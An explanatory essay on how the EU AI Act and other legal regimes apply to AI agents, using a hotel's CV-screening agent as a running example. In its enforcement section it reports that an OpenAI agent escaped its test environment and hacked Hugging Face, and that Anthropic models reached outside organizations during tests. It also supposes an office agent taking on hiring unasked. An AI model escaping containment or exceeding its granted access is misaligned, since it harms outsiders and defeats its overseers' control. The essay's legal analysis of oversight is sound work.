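The European Commission took a stricter view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on May 19, 2026. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes them. This weakens Hacker and Holweg's argument, because Article 25(1)(c) would still apply to a customer who ignored a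 clear exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Even so, the software company would be wise to state in all its materials whether customers may use the agent for hiring.

The hotel could not avoid the high-risk category by having an employee approve each rejection. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect the classification under the draft guidelines. Dividing the work between an agent that summarizes CVs and another system that ranks applicants would not help either. The draft treats such a combination as a single system if each part's output influences the decision, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

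### The Commission's preliminary answer

The Act does not mention agents as a category. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, on its help site, the European Commission writes that an agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model and be an AI system, so the rules for both apply. It says "typically" because people use "agent" for many different things, and it calls its position "only preliminary".

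According to the answer, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive when the Commission decides whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore face the stricter duties. Considering tool use when assessing a model makes technical sense, because developers now train models to use tools. The model's provider has to consider what the model could do with tools, while the agent's provider is responsible for the tools it connects to the model.

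The duties start at different times:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight prohibitions, including harmful manipulation (a ninth, on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content, follows in December 2026) |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and the AI Office's power to enforce the rules for GPAI models |
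| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery |

The EU postponed the last two dates from August 2026 and August 2027 in a package of amendments that the Council of the EU approved on June 29, 2026. The hotel's screening agent therefore does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts fully automated decisions about people.

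The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on July 20 (Piñeiro, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*, 2026), and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on November 12 (InfoEUROPA, *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa*, 2026). Separate guidelines on how a deployer becomes a provider were still in preparation in May. The Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents on November 16 as a possible subject for future work (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026), so detailed official guidance on agents may take some time.

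### Why adding tools does not make a company a model provider

The software company in the example connected a model to email and the web but left its parameters θ unchanged. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a GPAI model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification takes about a third as much compute as the original training. For GPT-3, that would be roughly 10²³ FLOP. Writing instructions, adding retrieval and connecting tools use no training compute.

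The rule is sensible, because a small company could not document how another company trained a model. But it also leaves the provider of an agent with few duties under the Act unless the agent's use is high-risk. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a coding agent that writes security updates and installs them on laptops around the world. A mistake could affect millions of people, yet this use is on neither of the Act's high-risk lists. The model's provider has duties, but it may not know which computers the agent can reach.

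Hacker and Holweg think a harness might add enough new risk to make its builder a model provider. They acknowledge the counterargument that such risk arises in the system, so the rules for models don't cover it. No court has decided the question.

### A separate regime for base agents

One way to close the gap would be to regulate "base agents", general agents that other companies build into many products. Besides the coding agent, Hacker and Holweg imagine an agent that evaluates people for employers, universities and hospitals, and an orchestrator that directs a network of smaller agents. The company that assembled a base agent would have duties similar to a GPAI model provider's, adapted to tool use and long series of actions.

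Their main argument for such a regime is efficiency. If 500 employers used the same evaluation agent, its provider could assess the harness once, so that each employer would not have to. The harness may also create risks that the rules for models do not address. And a company can build an agent on a small model that no GPAI duties cover. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text would take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, just under the lower threshold.

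Hacker and Holweg argue against separate duties for agents mainly because most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider already has to assess it. In their view, the agent only applies the model's capabilities, and separate duties would repeat the existing ones at a high cost to small companies. Other laws also cover some of the risks. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to secure digital products from December 2027, and people who suffer harm can sue under product liability law. Hacker and Holweg conclude that reform is not urgent and that base agents are still "more theoretical than empirically grounded".

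The harness has a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores, which makes the argument about channeling less convincing. This effect gives regulators a good reason to test widely used harnesses together with their models. It is not enough to justify a new legal category, because a higher score in puzzle games does not mean that an agent is more dangerous.

### Which part of an agent to regulate

Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, where interactions between agents create new risks. For high-risk uses, they would require a schedule setting how often people review an agent's work, what they check and how they record the results.

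Nannini and colleagues recommend that every provider start by making an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They argue that most agents share the same basic design, so the applicable law depends mainly on the field an agent is used in, what it does and whose rights it affects. In their list of common agents, one that handles refunds is subject to transparency and data protection obligations, while one that screens CVs is classed as high-risk.

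Osmond and Jego would focus on the harness and its permissions. Applied to the hotel's screening agent, the three approaches would lead a regulator to ask different questions:

| Focus | Question for the hotel |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | Who reviews the agent's rankings, how often, and what have they found? |
| External actions | Whose applications does the agent read, and what does it send to them? |
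| Permissions and design | Can the agent send a rejection without approval, and what software would stop it? |

The inventory of an agent's actions is the best starting point for working out which rules apply. It would show that the agent sends rejections to job applicants, whereas a list of permissions would show only that it can send email, which is also true of an agent that books tables. But nobody can list everything an agent might do with an unrestricted web browser. Permissions make a complete inventory possible by limiting what the agent can do.

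Orchestration becomes more important once the hotel uses several agents. If one agent leaves a qualification out of its summary and another uses that summary to rank the applicant, both may have acted within their permissions. A reviewer has to compare the ranking with the original application to find the mistake.

### The criticism that the Act regulates the wrong kind of thing

Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act is built around separate products. They say it assumes that a regulator can define a system's limits when it goes on sale, that the system's risks will stay fairly stable, and that each company's responsibilities are clear. They think these assumptions can work for conventional AI but are fragile for agents.

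One example is a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run as a small business. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would not have predicted this, because the results depended on the people dealing with the agent.

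They also describe a problem of "many hands". The model company knows how it trained the model, the software company knows the harness, and the hotel knows what it asked the agent to do. If the agent rejects a qualified applicant, each may lack the information to find out why. Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which supervises the model, and a national authority, which supervises the hiring system. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

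The Act's requirements can also be a poor fit for an agent's work. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) that requiring accuracy presupposes a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and people can reasonably disagree about the right result. The researchers add that the Act requires model providers to address deliberate misuse, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. They conclude that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice, and they want technical standards and guidance from the AI Office to close the gaps.

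### Four requirements that agents strain

**Intended purpose.** Osmond and Jego argue that a law based on intended purpose does not suit agents, because developers cannot foresee an agent's intermediate steps. This is a problem only when an unexpected step leads to a different purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants is screening them no matter which file it opens first. But suppose the hotel asks its general office agent to find someone for Saturday's breakfast shift, expecting it to write to current staff. Instead, the agent opens a folder of job applications, ranks the applicants and invites the top three. It has carried out a high-risk task, although neither the software company nor the hotel chose to use it for hiring. The simplest precaution is to deny the agent access to that folder.

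Osmond and Jego also think that the division between provider and deployer no longer holds when a customer takes an open model and adds a loop and access to a database. But under the Act, this customer is a "downstream provider", a provider of an AI system that integrates a model. Responsibility is harder to assign when the customer adds only one tool or changes a few permissions in an agent that another company built.

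High-risk systems must keep records that make their operation traceable. Hacker and Holweg doubt that recording every step is practical, partly because of the storage and energy it would take. Text needs little storage. If an agent adds 1,500 tokens at each of 20 steps and a token takes about four bytes, one run needs 120 kilobytes. At 400 applications a day, that is about 17.5 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. Saving a one-megabyte screenshot at every step would take almost three terabytes a year, which many companies could still afford. Interpreting the records is harder, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its choice.

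**Human oversight.** The Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent may act faster than anyone can follow, and that some of its actions can't be undone. If the hotel's agent mistakenly emails 300 rejections in two minutes, an employee who stops it after one minute can prevent about 150 of them but cannot recall the rest. A harness that holds all rejections for a day would give the employee time to check them. Oversight therefore depends on when the software lets an action take effect as well as how closely people watch.

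A provider generally has to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Unlike ordinary software, an agent can change without a new release because its saved notes affect how it behaves. Suppose the hotel's agent records which applicants the manager hires, and after three months it begins to favor people who live nearby, even though its parameters and software are the same. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioral drift, and they conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced does not currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The provider could keep dated copies of the notes and regularly rerun the same test applications to see whether the rankings have changed.

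### The reply that existing duties are enough

Hacker and Holweg accept that autonomy makes these requirements harder to meet, but they do not think existing law leaves agents uncovered. They argue that agents mostly pose the same kinds of risk as other AI systems, and that providers of more autonomous systems simply need stronger evidence that those systems are trustworthy. Nannini and colleagues similarly note that the Act deliberately defines AI systems by what they do, so that lawmakers do not have to write a new definition for every new design.

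This is a good answer to the claim that agents fall outside the law. It is less helpful to a company deciding how many rejections an employee must check, because neither the Act nor the unfinished technical standards settle that. Until December 2027, the "existing duties" for the hotel's agent are mainly the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions, along with data protection law.

The first enforcement cases concern agents still in testing. The AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organizations during the cybersecurity tests described earlier.

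Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission holds that a provider's duties cover a model from the start of its main training run to its retirement. Some lawyers reply that the Act exempts research and testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market or into service. The Hugging Face case shows that an agent can harm outsiders before that moment. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many such incidents occurred and what they have changed, but a court may have to decide how far the Commission's powers extend.

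### Rules outside the EU

Singapore has the most detailed of the three non-EU approaches considered here, but it is voluntary. IMDA's framework advises companies to choose suitable tasks for agents and limit their tools and data before deployment. Under this framework, the hotel would naturally start by asking whether the agent needs to send rejections at all, whereas under the EU Act it would start by asking whether hiring is a high-risk use.

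The United States has no federal law specifically for agents. NIST is working on voluntary standards for them and asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agent systems. NIST's definition of these systems covers the harness, so its approach is closer to Osmond and Jego's than to a rule based on training compute.

Courts and tribunals can also apply older law. Hacker and Holweg cite a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information about fares for bereaved travelers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate agent, but the tribunal treated it as part of the company's website and held the airline liable. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but it shows that a tribunal can hold a company responsible for a system's statements without deciding what kind of AI the system is.

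The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability rule would give model developers a strong incentive to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer also ran the agent. It is harder to apply when another company builds the harness and a customer sets the permissions. If the hotel let its agent send rejections without review, the model's developer could be liable for a decision that the hotel was in a better position to prevent.
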